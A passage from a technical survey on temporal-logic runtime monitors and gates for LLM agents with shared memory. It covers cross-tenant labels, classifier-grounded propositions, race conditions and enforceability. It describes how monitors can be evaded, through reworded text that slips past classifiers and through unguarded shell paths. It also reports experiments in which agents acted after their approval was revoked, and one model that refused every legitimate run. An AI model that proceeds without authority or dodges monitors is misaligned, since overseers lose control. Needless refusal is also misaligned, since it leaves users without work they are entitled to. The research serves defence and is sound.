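Labels that only grow eventually restrict too much, especially when a single process reads everything the agent sees. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh process, which clears the inherited labels. This is safe only if everything the new process receives still has its own labels. Otherwise the restart loses that data's labels, as the end of a session does.

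### Entries that combine several tenants' data

A paraphrase removes the wording that a text comparison relies on, but it does not affect a label that the harness attached to everything in the context. The harness should not rely on the model to identify where content came from. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that a model cannot do this reliably once several sources share a context.

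If a summary combines data from two tenants, its label has to include the restrictions on both. Costa and colleagues describe a confidentiality label that lists the authorised readers, where the join of two labels is the intersection of their lists. Suppose tenant A and the accountant may read one record, and tenant B and the accountant may read another. Only the accountant may then read a summary of both. Without the accountant on both lists, the intersection would be empty and nobody could read the summary. Writing a separate summary for each tenant avoids this, as long as the agent writes each one in a separate context.

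A monitor can use a list of owners in the same way. Let label(m, u) record that entry m may contain data from tenant u, and suppose the harness logs one such fact for each owner whenever a session retrieves m:

```
V8:  retrieve(s, m) AND label(m, u)
     AND (ONCE start(s, t)) AND NOT t = u
```

V8 matches when a session for A retrieves an entry that may contain B's data, the case that V1, V2 and V3 miss. Bhattarai and Vu give a similar example set in a research group. An agent learns one user's experimental methods, saves them in shared notes, and later reveals that user's unpublished work when somebody else asks what the group is doing.

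V8 can be no more precise than its labels. If each label covers a whole session, V8 flags nearly everything that V4 does. Blocking every matching entry also discards harmless content, and *SAFE-Mem* criticises existing provenance defences for losing legitimate information in this way.

### Who may remove a label?

Some labels eventually have to be removed. For example, Tenant B may publish a price list, or an employee may confirm that m1 is correct. Security researchers call removing a secrecy label "declassification" and promoting untrusted data to trusted "endorsement".

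The agent should not have this power, because an attacker who can persuade it to open r9 can probably persuade it that r9 is public. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a defence for multi-agent systems, uses a model's explanation as evidence but never lets it clear a label. A risky action goes ahead only if fixed rules determine that the task requires it and that its target is authorised. These rules always give the same answer for the same records, but an LLM helps to produce the records. On four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%.

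In ActPlane, whoever wrote a rule may clear its labels, but an agent cannot clear labels it inherited from a higher authority. Applied to tenants, this would let tenant B remove its own name from a merged entry but not tenant A's. Microsoft's version of FIDES can ask a person to approve a blocked call. Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many such requests get tired and may approve an attack.

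FIDES can also release an answer because its format limits how much it reveals. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit. But the bits add up over many sessions, and 20 answers can single out one record among a million. A limit on released information therefore has to apply to the total across sessions.

A monitor can track removals if the harness logs each authorised one as release(m, u). The label on m is then in force while this formula holds:

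```
(NOT release(m, u)) SINCE label(m, u)
```

For this formula, the harness should log each label only when it writes the entry, because logging it again at retrieval would cancel the release. The formula also doesn't extend a release to derived entries. If B releases m1, the summary m2 keeps B's label until somebody reviews it, which is inconvenient but safe. Wrongly trusting an entry is more dangerous. If an operator discovers that m1 should never have counted as trusted, every entry derived from it needs a new label, and the system can find them all only if it kept the derivation links.

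## What can be checked when the trace is natural language?

A label can record that an entry may contain tenant B's data, but some rules depend on what the entry says. A temporal-logic monitor cannot interpret text, so a program or a model must first turn each note or message into the yes-or-no facts that the formula uses. Researchers call this step grounding, and errors in it affect the monitor's verdicts.

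### Fields, judgements and questions with no agreed test

A predicate is a yes-or-no question about an event or an entry. How reliably a system can answer it depends on where the information comes from.

| Predicate | Source of the answer | Cross-session rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant u owns entry m | A field in the log | No session for one tenant retrieves an entry that another tenant owns |
| Entry m discloses tenant u's plans | A classifier that judges the text | No session for one tenant retrieves a note that discloses another tenant's plans |
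| Entry m makes the agent less loyal to its users | No agreed test | No entry makes the agent less loyal to users in later sessions |

A monitor can check the ownership rule exactly if the harness fills in the field correctly. The disclosure rule has almost the same formula as V8, but a classifier fills the "discloses" table when the agent writes an entry:

```
V9:  retrieve(s, m) AND (ONCE discloses(m, u))
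     AND (ONCE start(s, t)) AND NOT t = u
```

Careful reviewers would usually agree on whether a note reveals B's launch date, so an operator can label a sample of notes by hand and measure the classifier's error rate. They would disagree about which notes make an agent less loyal, so their labels would not be a reliable standard for measuring a classifier. The operator would do better to replace the loyalty rule with a narrower one, such as "no entry contains an instruction to hide the agent's actions from the user".

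Written policies often mix these kinds of predicate. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that must greet each customer warmly and provide its identification number before continuing. A program can search for the number, but deciding whether the greeting was warm takes judgement.

Better logging can let a monitor check a recorded field instead of relying on a judgement about what some text means. For example, the harness can log an approval event when a user presses a button to approve an action, whereas a classifier has to work out what the user approved if they type "fine, go ahead". *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* warns that a model's own statement that somebody approved an action is not evidence of approval. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* found that the logs in public agent-security benchmarks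 mostly lack approvals, timestamps and state changes, so a temporal rule applied to them can do little more than classify risky actions.

### Choosing the propositions

If an operator asked a classifier directly whether a note breaks the policy, the formula would only repeat the classifier's conclusion. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *SpecGuard* about their monitor for multi-turn jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules over several turns of a conversation. They also warn against the opposite mistake of recording only surface cues, such as particular words, because a paraphrase can change the result.

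SpecGuard uses 15 propositions that lie between these extremes. For example, one holds when the user has set a harmful objective, another when the assistant has given procedural detail, and another when the assistant has effectively refused. SpecGuard stores the supporting text with each proposition, and a proposition about the user's message cannot depend on the reply that follows. Ten temporal rules combine the propositions, and every rule requires evidence that the assistant gave substantive help, so a harmful request alone never triggers an alarm.

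For V9, "this note gives a date for one of B's product launches" is a better proposition than "this note will cause a leak", because a reviewer can check the first against the note, while the second already contains the verdict.

SpecGuard's rules cover only one turn or two adjacent turns. They represent longer history through propositions such as "an objective set earlier is still active", and the grounding step has to determine whether these are true. This keeps the formulas simple but moves part of the temporal reasoning out of the logic. A cross-session version would need a grounding step with access to earlier sessions.

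### When no exact monitor exists

Even perfect grounding cannot recover information that the log leaves out. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* states the requirement precisely. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives from trace τ, after any filtering or summarising, and let b(τ) be the correct answer for that trace. An exact monitor exists if and only if this condition holds:

```
for all possible traces τ and τ′:
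    if obs(τ) = obs(τ′), then b(τ) = b(τ′)
```

A monitor can be correct on every trace only if traces that look the same to it always need the same answer. It gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so if two such traces needed different answers, it would be wrong about one of them. Conversely, if the condition holds, we can define a function that returns the shared answer for each input. This proves that the function exists but doesn't show how to compute it.

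Suppose a log stores the summary of each entry but not its owner, and does not record which tenant the writing session served. Two different histories then produce the same log:

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1 works for | A | B |
| Session 1 stores | "Launch moved to March" | "Launch moved to March" |
| Session 2, working for A, retrieves the summary | Harmless | Violation |

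No monitor can classify both histories correctly from this log alone, and a better language model would not help, because the text is identical. The operator can block both retrievals, which is safe but stops A from using its own notes, or allow both and miss the violation. Adding the owner to the log lets a monitor tell the two histories apart.

The condition covers only traces that can occur in the deployment. If every tenant had a separate memory store, a session for A could never retrieve B's summary, and the same log would be sufficient. Whether a log is sufficient also depends on what the monitor must decide. A log may be good enough to detect every bad prefix but not to distinguish the verdicts "true" and "?".

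Filtering events can break the condition less visibly. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* describes a rule under which an approval is valid only if it is among the last six observations. If a filter removes diagnostic events before the monitor counts, an older approval can fall within those six and be treated as valid.

A classifier is also part of obs. Suppose one note indirectly discloses B's plans and another is harmless, but the classifier marks both as harmless. If the traces are otherwise the same, the monitor receives identical input for both, and no formula can correct the mistake. An operator using a fallible classifier can usually hope only for a low error rate.

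### TemporalGuard and TRAC

TemporalGuard (Itay Cohen, Klaus Havelund and colleagues, 2026) applies past-time rules to conversations with an LLM. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe it as a past-time temporal logic that enforces constraints on the conversation so far. They add that its designers also address semantic grounding to extract temporal formulas.

For example, a monitor of this kind could check that an assistant reveals account details only after the user has proved their identity. Grounding would label a message "verified" if it contains the correct passcode and "reveals" if it gives account details. The formula is "always, if reveals, then ONCE verified", and the monitor needs to store only one bit to check it.

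Across sessions, the operator would have to save a separate bit for each user. Otherwise, Alice's passcode would unlock Bob's account.

Nikolaou and colleagues give no detection rates for TemporalGuard. TRAC, a family of algorithms by Alamdari and colleagues, provides better evidence about the general approach. In TRAC, a language model labels the events and a formula-rewriting LTL monitor checks the rule. Even with small models as labellers, TRAC matched or exceeded frontier models that judged compliance on their own.

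Controlled experiments suggest that this is because LLMs become markedly less accurate at temporal reasoning as the relevant events move further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grows. Paying an invoice months later still counts under the rule "every valid invoice is eventually paid", but the long gap makes this harder for an LLM to recognise. Cross-session rules often involve such gaps, so leaving the temporal reasoning to a monitor should help. The labeller can still make mistakes about individual events, though, and those mistakes may stay in the monitor's state for a long time.

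### How small errors add up

Suppose a classifier wrongly reports an event 0.1% of the time, and its errors are independent. Under ONCE, a single false report sets the stored value to "yes" permanently. The chance of this happening within 500 events is:

```
1 − 0.999^500  ≈  0.39
```

A tenant that writes 200 entries a day reaches 500 entries in two and a half days. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 1% over a year of 73,000 entries would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 7 million per entry.

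Variables limit the damage a false report can do. In V9, it affects only one entry, but in a rule about whether the agent has *ever* stored a suspicious note, it may restrict everything the agent does afterwards. A false report under a NOT hides violations instead, as with a Bloom filter, and a falsely reported approval under ONCE can keep a gate open permanently.

Requiring two reports before setting the latch would reduce the 39% to about 9%. But the monitor would then ignore a real event that occurred only once, even if the classifier detected it.

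The chance of missing at least one event also grows with the number of events in a violation. If a violation involves three events and the classifier recognises each one 95% of the time, it catches all three with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. For ten events, the probability is about 60%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) applies the same multiplication to whole conversations, where a 0.95 guarantee for each turn falls to 0.08 over 50 turns.

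Real errors are rarely independent, since a classifier that misreads one note will probably misread similar notes. With the error rates fixed, the results can vary within these limits:

| Result | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| False latch within 500 events | 0.1% | 39% | 50% |
| All three events recognised | 95% | 86% | 85% |

The independent figures are therefore fairly close to the worst case, but only if the error rates are right, and an attacker can change those rates. If a classifier misses 5% of harmful notes, independently for each wording, an attacker who can test 45 wordings has a 90% chance of finding one it misses.

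A classifier can also produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose tenants write a total of 200,000 entries a day, and 20 of them disclose another tenant's plans. A classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate would correctly flag 19 entries and wrongly flag about 200, so fewer than one in ten flagged entries would be real disclosures.

### Verdicts that keep the uncertainty

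A yes-or-no proposition hides the difference between a confident judgement and a guess. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace each proposition with an opinion, which consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1, along with a prior probability. If r observations support a statement and s contradict it, the three parts are:

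```
belief       =  r / (r + s + W)
disbelief    =  s / (r + s + W)
uncertainty  =  W / (r + s + W)
```

W determines how quickly uncertainty falls and is often 2. With three observations for a statement and one against it, belief is 0.50 and uncertainty is 0.33. With 30 for and 10 against, the ratio is the same, but belief is 0.71 and uncertainty is only 0.05. A monitor that required belief of at least 0.7 and uncertainty of at most 0.1 would raise an alarm only in the second case.

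In Subjective LTL, "always" and "eventually" combine opinions over time. Whoever writes the rule chooses how, for example by adding up independent evidence or by averaging observations that depend on each other. The choice matters for memory because if a classifier reads the same planted note in ten sessions, treating the readings as independent would make the monitor's confidence far too high.

The rule's author must also choose the right statement to gather evidence about. "Entry m discloses B's plans" works well because every reading of m bears on the same question. "Some entry in the store discloses B's plans" works badly if the monitor adds up the results for different entries. With one disclosure and 99 harmless notes, belief would be about 0.01, although the statement is true. The language also has no UNTIL, and its operators refer to future states, so it cannot directly express a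 rule that uses SINCE. Herd and colleagues illustrate the language with a simple example and leave the choice of thresholds to the application.

Kekatos and colleagues use a simpler method with four verdicts, in increasing order of severity: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. RV-LTL has the same four verdicts, but there "presumably" means that later events could change the result, whereas here it means that a judgement came from a fallible component such as a content test.

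The system checks three aspects of a policy separately: where data and vehicles may go, the order and timing of events, and the content of text. The combined verdict is the most severe of the three. If the release of a record satisfies the rules on place and time but a content test finds signs of private data, the combined verdict is "presumably violated". A content test cannot produce a definite "violated" on its own. The operator can decide in advance whether the system blocks presumed violations or refers them to a person.

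Kekatos and colleagues tested the system on simulated medical evacuation and military supply, with nine attacks and nine harmless runs for each. Every attack succeeded without protection, but none did when the system blocked both definite and presumed violations, and it blocked no harmless run. The content test only looked for words from a fixed list, so we can learn little from these results about attackers who rephrase their text. "Presumably" also has no probability attached, because nobody had measured how often the word list was wrong.

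### Translating a policy into a formula

Even with perfect propositions, a monitor will check the wrong rule if the formula doesn't match the policy. For example, "A may read B's records only with B's approval" could require one approval for all time, one approval that lasts until B revokes it, or a new approval for every read. The wording fits all three, so the translator has to choose one.

Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, had an LLM translate plain-language rules into past-time LTL and then build the monitor. Some of their prompts had the LLM check its own output, which significantly improved it. *The Power of Reframing* (2026) describes a tool that lets the user choose between several interpretations of a description. It generates code for each interpretation, searches for traces on which the versions give different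 verdicts, and explains the differences. For the approval rule, a trace with one approval followed by two reads would distinguish "one approval for all time" from "a new approval for every read".

Nikolaou and colleagues give recent accuracy figures. CaMeLoT checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, and can derive some of the rules from the user's request. The LLM fills in one of ten templates, such as "b is allowed only after a", and ordinary code rejects unknown tool names and produces the formula.

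In a test on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025, identified exactly the right set of required actions in 85 tasks (87.6%). Counting actions that it correctly treated as conditional raises this to 88 tasks (90.7%). The test compared sets of actions, not the full meaning of each formula, and it used requests for single tasks, which are usually simpler than a company's written policy.

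They also asked four models to write formulas directly. The next table shows how many tasks received only formulas with valid syntax and known names:

| Method | Tasks with only valid formulas, out of 97 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with templates | 97 |

A valid formula can still express the wrong rule. With templates, every formula was valid, but the set of required actions was exactly right in 85 of the 97 tasks. In a further 20 cases that the researchers wrote to suit the templates, the formulas all matched handwritten ones, accepting all 20 correct plans and rejecting all 20 that broke a rule.

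A translator that gets each rule right 90.7% of the time, independently, would get every rule in a ten-rule policy right only 38% of the time. Cross-session rules may be harder to translate, because the formulas in these studies have no variables. A translator for V2 must also connect the right sessions and entries. If it omitted "NOT q = s", the rule would also cover notes that a session wrote itself.

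Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that nobody should accept an LLM-generated property without validating it. This is feasible because a formula rarely changes, so an expert can review it once and test it on example traces before deployment, whereas a classifier faces new text every day. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) takes another approach, using a statistical technique called selective conformal prediction to let the translator decline uncertain cases.

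### Which guarantees remain

Even when a model supplies the propositions, the logical part of the check stays exact, so the same sequence of propositions always produces the same verdict. If the system stores the propositions with their supporting text, as SpecGuard does, an auditor can replay an alarm and find the sentence that led to it. The auditor needs the model's original output because running the model again may give a different answer.

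The verdict about the agent itself is correct if the formula expresses the policy, the log contains enough information and the classifier is right about every relevant event. A weaker condition is enough to rule out missed violations. The "discloses" table is not under a NOT in V9, so V9 never misses a violation if the classifier never misses a disclosure, even if it also flags many harmless notes. For a table under one NOT, such as approvals, the classifier must instead never report an approval that nobody gave.

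An operator who has only measured the classifier's error rates gets a statistical guarantee. If a violation involves k events and the classifier misses each with probability at most ε, the chance that it misses at least one is at most k × ε, even if the errors are correlated. For three events and a 5% miss rate, this is 15%. The bound applies only to text like the sample used to measure the miss rate, and an attacker has an incentive to write text that differs from that sample.

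Structured fields can reduce reliance on the classifier. V8 uses ownership labels to find every retrieval that may expose another tenant's data, and a classifier could then examine only those retrievals. If five of 500 retrievals match V8 and all five are harmless, a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate has a 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm, compared with 39% if it examined all 500. The classifier could also wrongly clear a real disclosure, so an operator who cannot tolerate that risk should block every V8 match and accept more false alarms.

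## Can a monitor block a violation while other sessions are running?

An operator who wants to block every V8 match needs the verdict before the agent receives the data. A monitor that reads the log afterwards can report the read at step 6, but by then tenant B's record is in the session's context. To prevent the read, a monitor has to act as a gate, which means the harness holds the request until the monitor returns a verdict and does not execute it if the monitor refuses. Other sessions make this harder, because they can change the relevant facts between the verdict and the read.

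### What a monitor can enforce by stopping the agent

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is stop a system that is about to break them. The answer is only safety properties, for three reasons:

- The monitor sees a single trace, so the policy must judge each trace on its own.
- The monitor can't see the future. If the trace so far breaks the policy, the monitor must stop the system even if a later event might have repaired the fault, because that event may never come.
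- The monitor must stop a violating system after finitely many events.

Together, these requirements mean that every violation has a bad prefix. A rule about dependence fails the first requirement. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy that rules it out. A gate that uses V2 would also be stricter than the rule, because it would block some harmless reads along with the ones that memory caused.

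A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties even by stopping the system. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the system stops, so the wait still exceeds the limit. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, stopping the system prevents the violation.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, make this precise by dividing events into those a monitor can block and those it can only observe, such as clock ticks and changes to permissions. Stopping the system can enforce a policy only if the event that completes a violation is always one the monitor can block. This separates rules that look alike:

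| Rule | Event that completes a violation | Can stopping the agent prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A reads B's records only while B's permission is in force (V5) | The read | Yes |
| No session for A retrieves an entry that may contain B's data (V8) | The retrieval | Yes |
| The agent honours every deletion request within 30 days (V7) | The passing of the deadline | No |
| The store holds no copy of B's data unless B's permission is in force | B's revocation | No |

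The last rule fails because the monitor cannot refuse B's revocation. Its author could forbid retrieving the copy instead, which a gate can block.

### Changing and delaying actions

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than stop the agent. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can report to the program that an action has succeeded while holding it back, then carry it out once the held sequence satisfies the policy.

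Suppose a session that saves notes must eventually run a privacy check on them. This requirement is not a safety property, because the check could always come later. The monitor can still hold the notes until the check has run, so unchecked notes never reach the store.

The method works for "infinite renewal" properties, in which an infinite trace is allowed exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are allowed. These include every safety property and some liveness properties. They don't include the rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed, if the program can use several resources at once. The program may keep opening new resources before closing old ones, so there may never be a moment when all of them are closed. "The agent eventually honours every deletion request" is excluded for the same reason.

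Ligatti and colleagues also point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email and then wait for the reply. Reads pose a similar problem because the agent needs the record's content to choose its next step. Holding back actions is therefore more useful for memory writes than for cross-tenant reads.

To enforce the deletion deadline, a monitor must be able to act on its own. Hublet and colleagues describe enforcement for MFOTL in which the enforcer may suppress some events and cause others. Such an enforcer could delete the entry itself just before day 30. They call enforcement transparent if the enforcer intervenes only when the policy would otherwise be violated. Their tool WhyEnf checks whether a formula belongs to a class that it can enforce. Knowledge of the program also helps. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes a classification of monitors that takes into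 account what prior analysis has revealed about the program's possible paths.

### When a gate prevents every violation

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* sets out what a gate needs in order to guarantee prevention. Let L be the set of allowed sequences of completed effects. L contains the empty sequence, and every prefix of an allowed sequence is also allowed. Let u be the effects completed so far, and x the one now waiting. The argument makes four assumptions:

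1. Every effect passes through a gate.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so that the gate judges x against the actual u.
3. The gate rejects x whenever the sequence ux is not in L.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, really does keep x from happening.

The proof is an induction over completed effects:

```
Start:            u is empty, so u is in L
Gate blocks x:    u does not change, so u is still in L
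Gate releases x:  ux must be in L, and ux becomes the new u
```

No step refers to the LLM, so the guarantee holds however the model behaves, provided the assumptions are met. Meeting them is the hard part. An agent with a command line can break the first assumption by reading the database with a script. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining agent controls, lists shell commands, browser automation, remote agents and recovery procedures among the paths to check. In one of its tests, an effect happened immediately through an unguarded path, although every cryptographic check on the normal path was intact. The fourth assumption fails if the harness lets requests through when the monitor times out.

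### Attempts and completed effects

The log needs separate entries for attempts and effects, because a blocked request is an attempt that has no effect. Suppose a monitor checks "always, no forbidden request" and the agent makes a forbidden request. The gate blocks it, but the trace of attempts now contains a bad prefix, so the monitor's verdict stays "false" permanently. If the gate blocks whenever the verdict is "false", it will refuse every later request, including harmless ones from other sessions.

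Resetting the monitor after each block is worse. The next table applies three designs to V2, starting after session 3 has retrieved m2:

| Request | Verdict stays "false" | Monitor resets after a block | Gate judges each request on the full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 3 asks for r9 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Session 3 asks for r9 again | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Session 5, which has retrieved nothing, asks for r9 on the accountant's instructions | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

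The reset empties the table of retrievals, so session 3 gets the record by requesting it twice. The last design checks only whether V2 matches the current request, and keeps the history V2 needs. An operator who wants a harsher response can end session 3 and leave the other sessions running. A separate audit monitor can still log the attempt.

The distinction also affects formulas that look back at reads. Under V4, a refused request for B's record returns no data, so the session's notes should not count as containing B's data. Likewise, a refused request should not use up a permission that covers a single read. The harness should therefore log a request when it arrives and a read only when it succeeds.

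### A race between two sessions

The second assumption of the prevention argument is the hardest to meet when sessions run at the same time. Suppose B has given A permission to read its records, and the gate enforces V5:

| Moment | Session 3, for tenant A | Session 4, for tenant B | Permission in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for r9; the gate finds a valid permission | | Yes |
| 2 | | B revokes the permission | No |
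| 3 | The harness executes the read | | No |

The gate evaluated the read as if it directly followed the permission, but in the completed trace the read follows the revocation. An offline monitor would match V5 at moment 3 and report a violation that the gate had allowed. A perfectly ordered log doesn't prevent this, because recording the order of events does not delay or block any of them.

The check and the read must form one indivisible step, known as atomic check-and-release:

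```
begin transaction
    if B's permission to A is in force:  read r9 and log the read
    otherwise:                           refuse
end transaction
```

Revocations must use the same lock, so that none can take effect between the check and the read. The gate then refuses B's read if the revocation came first, and otherwise the read happens while B's permission is still in force. The gate must also hold the lock while it checks a single-read permission and marks it used, or two sessions could both find it unused.

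A database can also do this with version numbers, executing a request only if the version is still the one the gate saw. To catch a revoked permission, it must compare the permission's version, because revoking the permission does not change record r9. Checking only the permission can miss a change to the data. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested an approval system in which one session's request to write a file waited for release while another session changed the file. The approval was still valid when the system released the write, but the system did not compare the file's version, so the write replaced the newer content. This happened in one live run. In separate controlled tests, tying each approval to a file version blocked all 160 conflicting writes.

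When one service holds the permissions and another holds the records, they may not share a lock. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses a reservation instead. The permission service issues a pass that covers one exact action, works once and soon expires, and the record service uses up the pass in the same step as the action. A revocation may then take effect after a short delay. If the pass lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the action can happen at most τ + 2ε after the permission service issued the pass. With a one-second pass and clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds, the limit is 1.01 seconds.

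To test the alternatives, Santos-Grueiro withdrew an approval after the last preliminary check and before the write. Three methods let the write through in all 15 runs each: comparing the record's version, having the client recheck both services, and rechecking both without a common lock. The reservation blocked it in all 15. Santos-Grueiro forced this timing in every run, so the results don't show how often it would arise by chance.

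The process typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds from the first check to the write when requests came one at a time. Under heavier load, a pass that is too short can expire before the record service uses it. With 16 workers writing to different records on one cloud machine, 95.5% of the writes finished within a 100-millisecond pass, and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. When all 16 wrote to the same record, only one could succeed, because its write changed the version that the others had checked. Reads don't change the version, so ordinary cross-tenant reads would not block one another this way.

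An atomic check orders events but cannot undo them. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that, for machinery, every change of state comes either before or after the authorisation, but the physical action that follows is not part of the atomic step. If B revokes its permission a millisecond after session 3 reads r9, the record is already in that session's context. After that, only a rule about later use, such as V4 with a permission clause, can limit what happens to the record.

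### Do agents notice that an approval has gone?

A gate matters more because agents do not reliably stop when they lose permission, according to the first version of *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (July 2026), which introduced a gate called CommitGuard. In 216 runs, the researcher invalidated something the agent's authority depended on, such as an approval or the version of a record, and the agent went ahead in 207. Across all 270 runs, including 54 without interference, 262 appeared successful but only 55 were authorised.

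The November revision, which calls the gate CommitGate, shows that this result depends heavily on the model. All 207 came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that had received a flag indicating that the check had failed. Given the same flag, the four other models each went ahead in 0 to 8 runs. They were also too cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, refused to proceed in all 54 runs where nothing was wrong.

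A more realistic test in the revision gave agents 18 tasks with real tool calls, and changed the facts during the task. The system prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The next table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
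| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider declined to answer some requests.)

Without a signal, the agent could not discover 22 of the 36 changes, so the first column partly measures missing information. The last column is more worrying, because most models seldom used the status tool after the change. GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 of 36 runs and did much better. But even a careful agent can lose its permission just after checking the status tool, so the service still has to check the permission itself.

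CommitGate also guards against combining facts from different approvals. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a record and is still live, while approval 4 covers the current version 8 but has been revoked. A gate that asks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version finds both, although no live approval covers version 8. In first-order logic, the mistake is to use two quantifiers where the rule needs one:

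```
Wrong:  (EXISTS p. live(p)) AND (EXISTS p. current(p))
Right:  EXISTS p. (live(p) AND current(p))
```

### What one session can know about another

Some agent systems have no common lock, and each agent decides based on the messages it has received. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) defines a logic for such decisions. An event is visible to an agent if a chain of local steps and delivered messages leads from that event to the agent's current event. Besides SINCE, the logic has an operator @P(φ), which evaluates φ at the latest visible event of participant P.

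Each participant tracks visibility with a vector clock, a list that counts how many events of each participant it can see. When it receives a message, it takes the larger of the two counts for every participant, then adds one to its own. Here is the race again, with P as the permission service:

| Event | Clock afterwards: P, session 3, session 4 |
|---|---|
| P records B's permission | 1, 0, 0 |
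| P sends word of it to session 3 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Session 3 receives the message | 2, 1, 0 |
| Session 4 sends B's revocation to P | 0, 0, 1 |
| P receives and records the revocation | 3, 0, 1 |
| P sends a notice to session 3, still in transit | 4, 0, 1 |
| Session 3 decides whether to read r9 | 2, 2, 0 |

Session 3 evaluates "@P(no revocation SINCE permission)". Its clock shows two events of P, and the permission was in force at the second, so the formula is true and the read goes ahead. Once the notice arrives, the clock includes P's fourth event and the formula becomes false. The monitor does not need P's history, because each message carries the sender's clock and the current truth values of the subformulas. The receiver keeps whichever values have the higher count, so an old message that arrives late cannot overwrite newer information.

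Bollig proves that each monitor computes exactly the value the logic defines at each event, and the proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean. The definition covers only visible events, so the theorem guarantees that session 3's conclusion is correct given the events visible to it, but not that B's permission is still in force. In Bollig's example, an agent merges a software patch because it has seen the tests pass, while the message reporting a later failure is still on its way.

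This is acceptable for a rule such as "do not act on a permission after learning that it has ended". If revocation must take effect at once, the system needs the atomic check. In the patch example, the monitor took about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 KB to each message. In a scaling test, the added data grew from 1.1 KB with 2 participants to 17 KB with 32. An operator with thousands of sessions would therefore want to track only the participants that a formula names, which Bollig says is possible.

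### Events that arrive late or out of order

Events from different sessions may reach a central monitor late, out of order or not at all. Suppose the monitor knows of a permission at 09:00 and a read at 12:00, but has no events from one server for the hour from 10:00. If it assumes that nothing happened on that server during that hour, it will accept the read. A revocation from 10:30 could then arrive and show that the monitor should have rejected it.

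*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* represents such gaps explicitly. The monitor starts with one gap that covers all of time. Each message fills in a single moment, and the monitor closes a gap once it has evidence, such as consecutive event numbers, that nothing else happened there. Until then, a formula that depends on the gap is "unknown". This "unknown" can concern the past as well as the future, unlike "?" in LTL₃, which means only that the future is open.

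The paper proves that filling a gap can change "unknown" to "true" or "false" but can never reverse a definite verdict. In the example, the verdict on the read stays "unknown" until the monitor has accounted for the missing hour. An audit can wait that long, but a gate has to either delay the action or treat "unknown" as a refusal. In both cases, a server that stops reporting could hold up legitimate work.

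The prototype handled hundreds of events per second when messages arrived out of order. At 100 events per write, the 1,000 tenants in the earlier storage example would produce about 230 events per second, which leaves little spare capacity for busy periods. The prototype's logic is also narrower than MFOTL because its variables can only take values from the current event, and the version in the paper has no past operators. The permission rule would have to be rewritten in terms of the future, as "after a revocation, no read until a new permission".

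For memory entries, the store can prevent the most dangerous gaps by saving each entry with its links and labels in one transaction, so that no session can retrieve an entry whose origin has not yet reached the monitor. Otherwise, session 3 could retrieve m2 before the monitor received derive(m2, m1), and the gate would check m2 without the record that it came from m1.

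## How have temporal-logic monitors performed on LLM agents?

Researchers have tested at least six monitors that check agents against temporal rules, and most stopped or detected the great majority of violations. However, every test took place within a single run or task, so none covered a rule that spans sessions.

### Six systems compared

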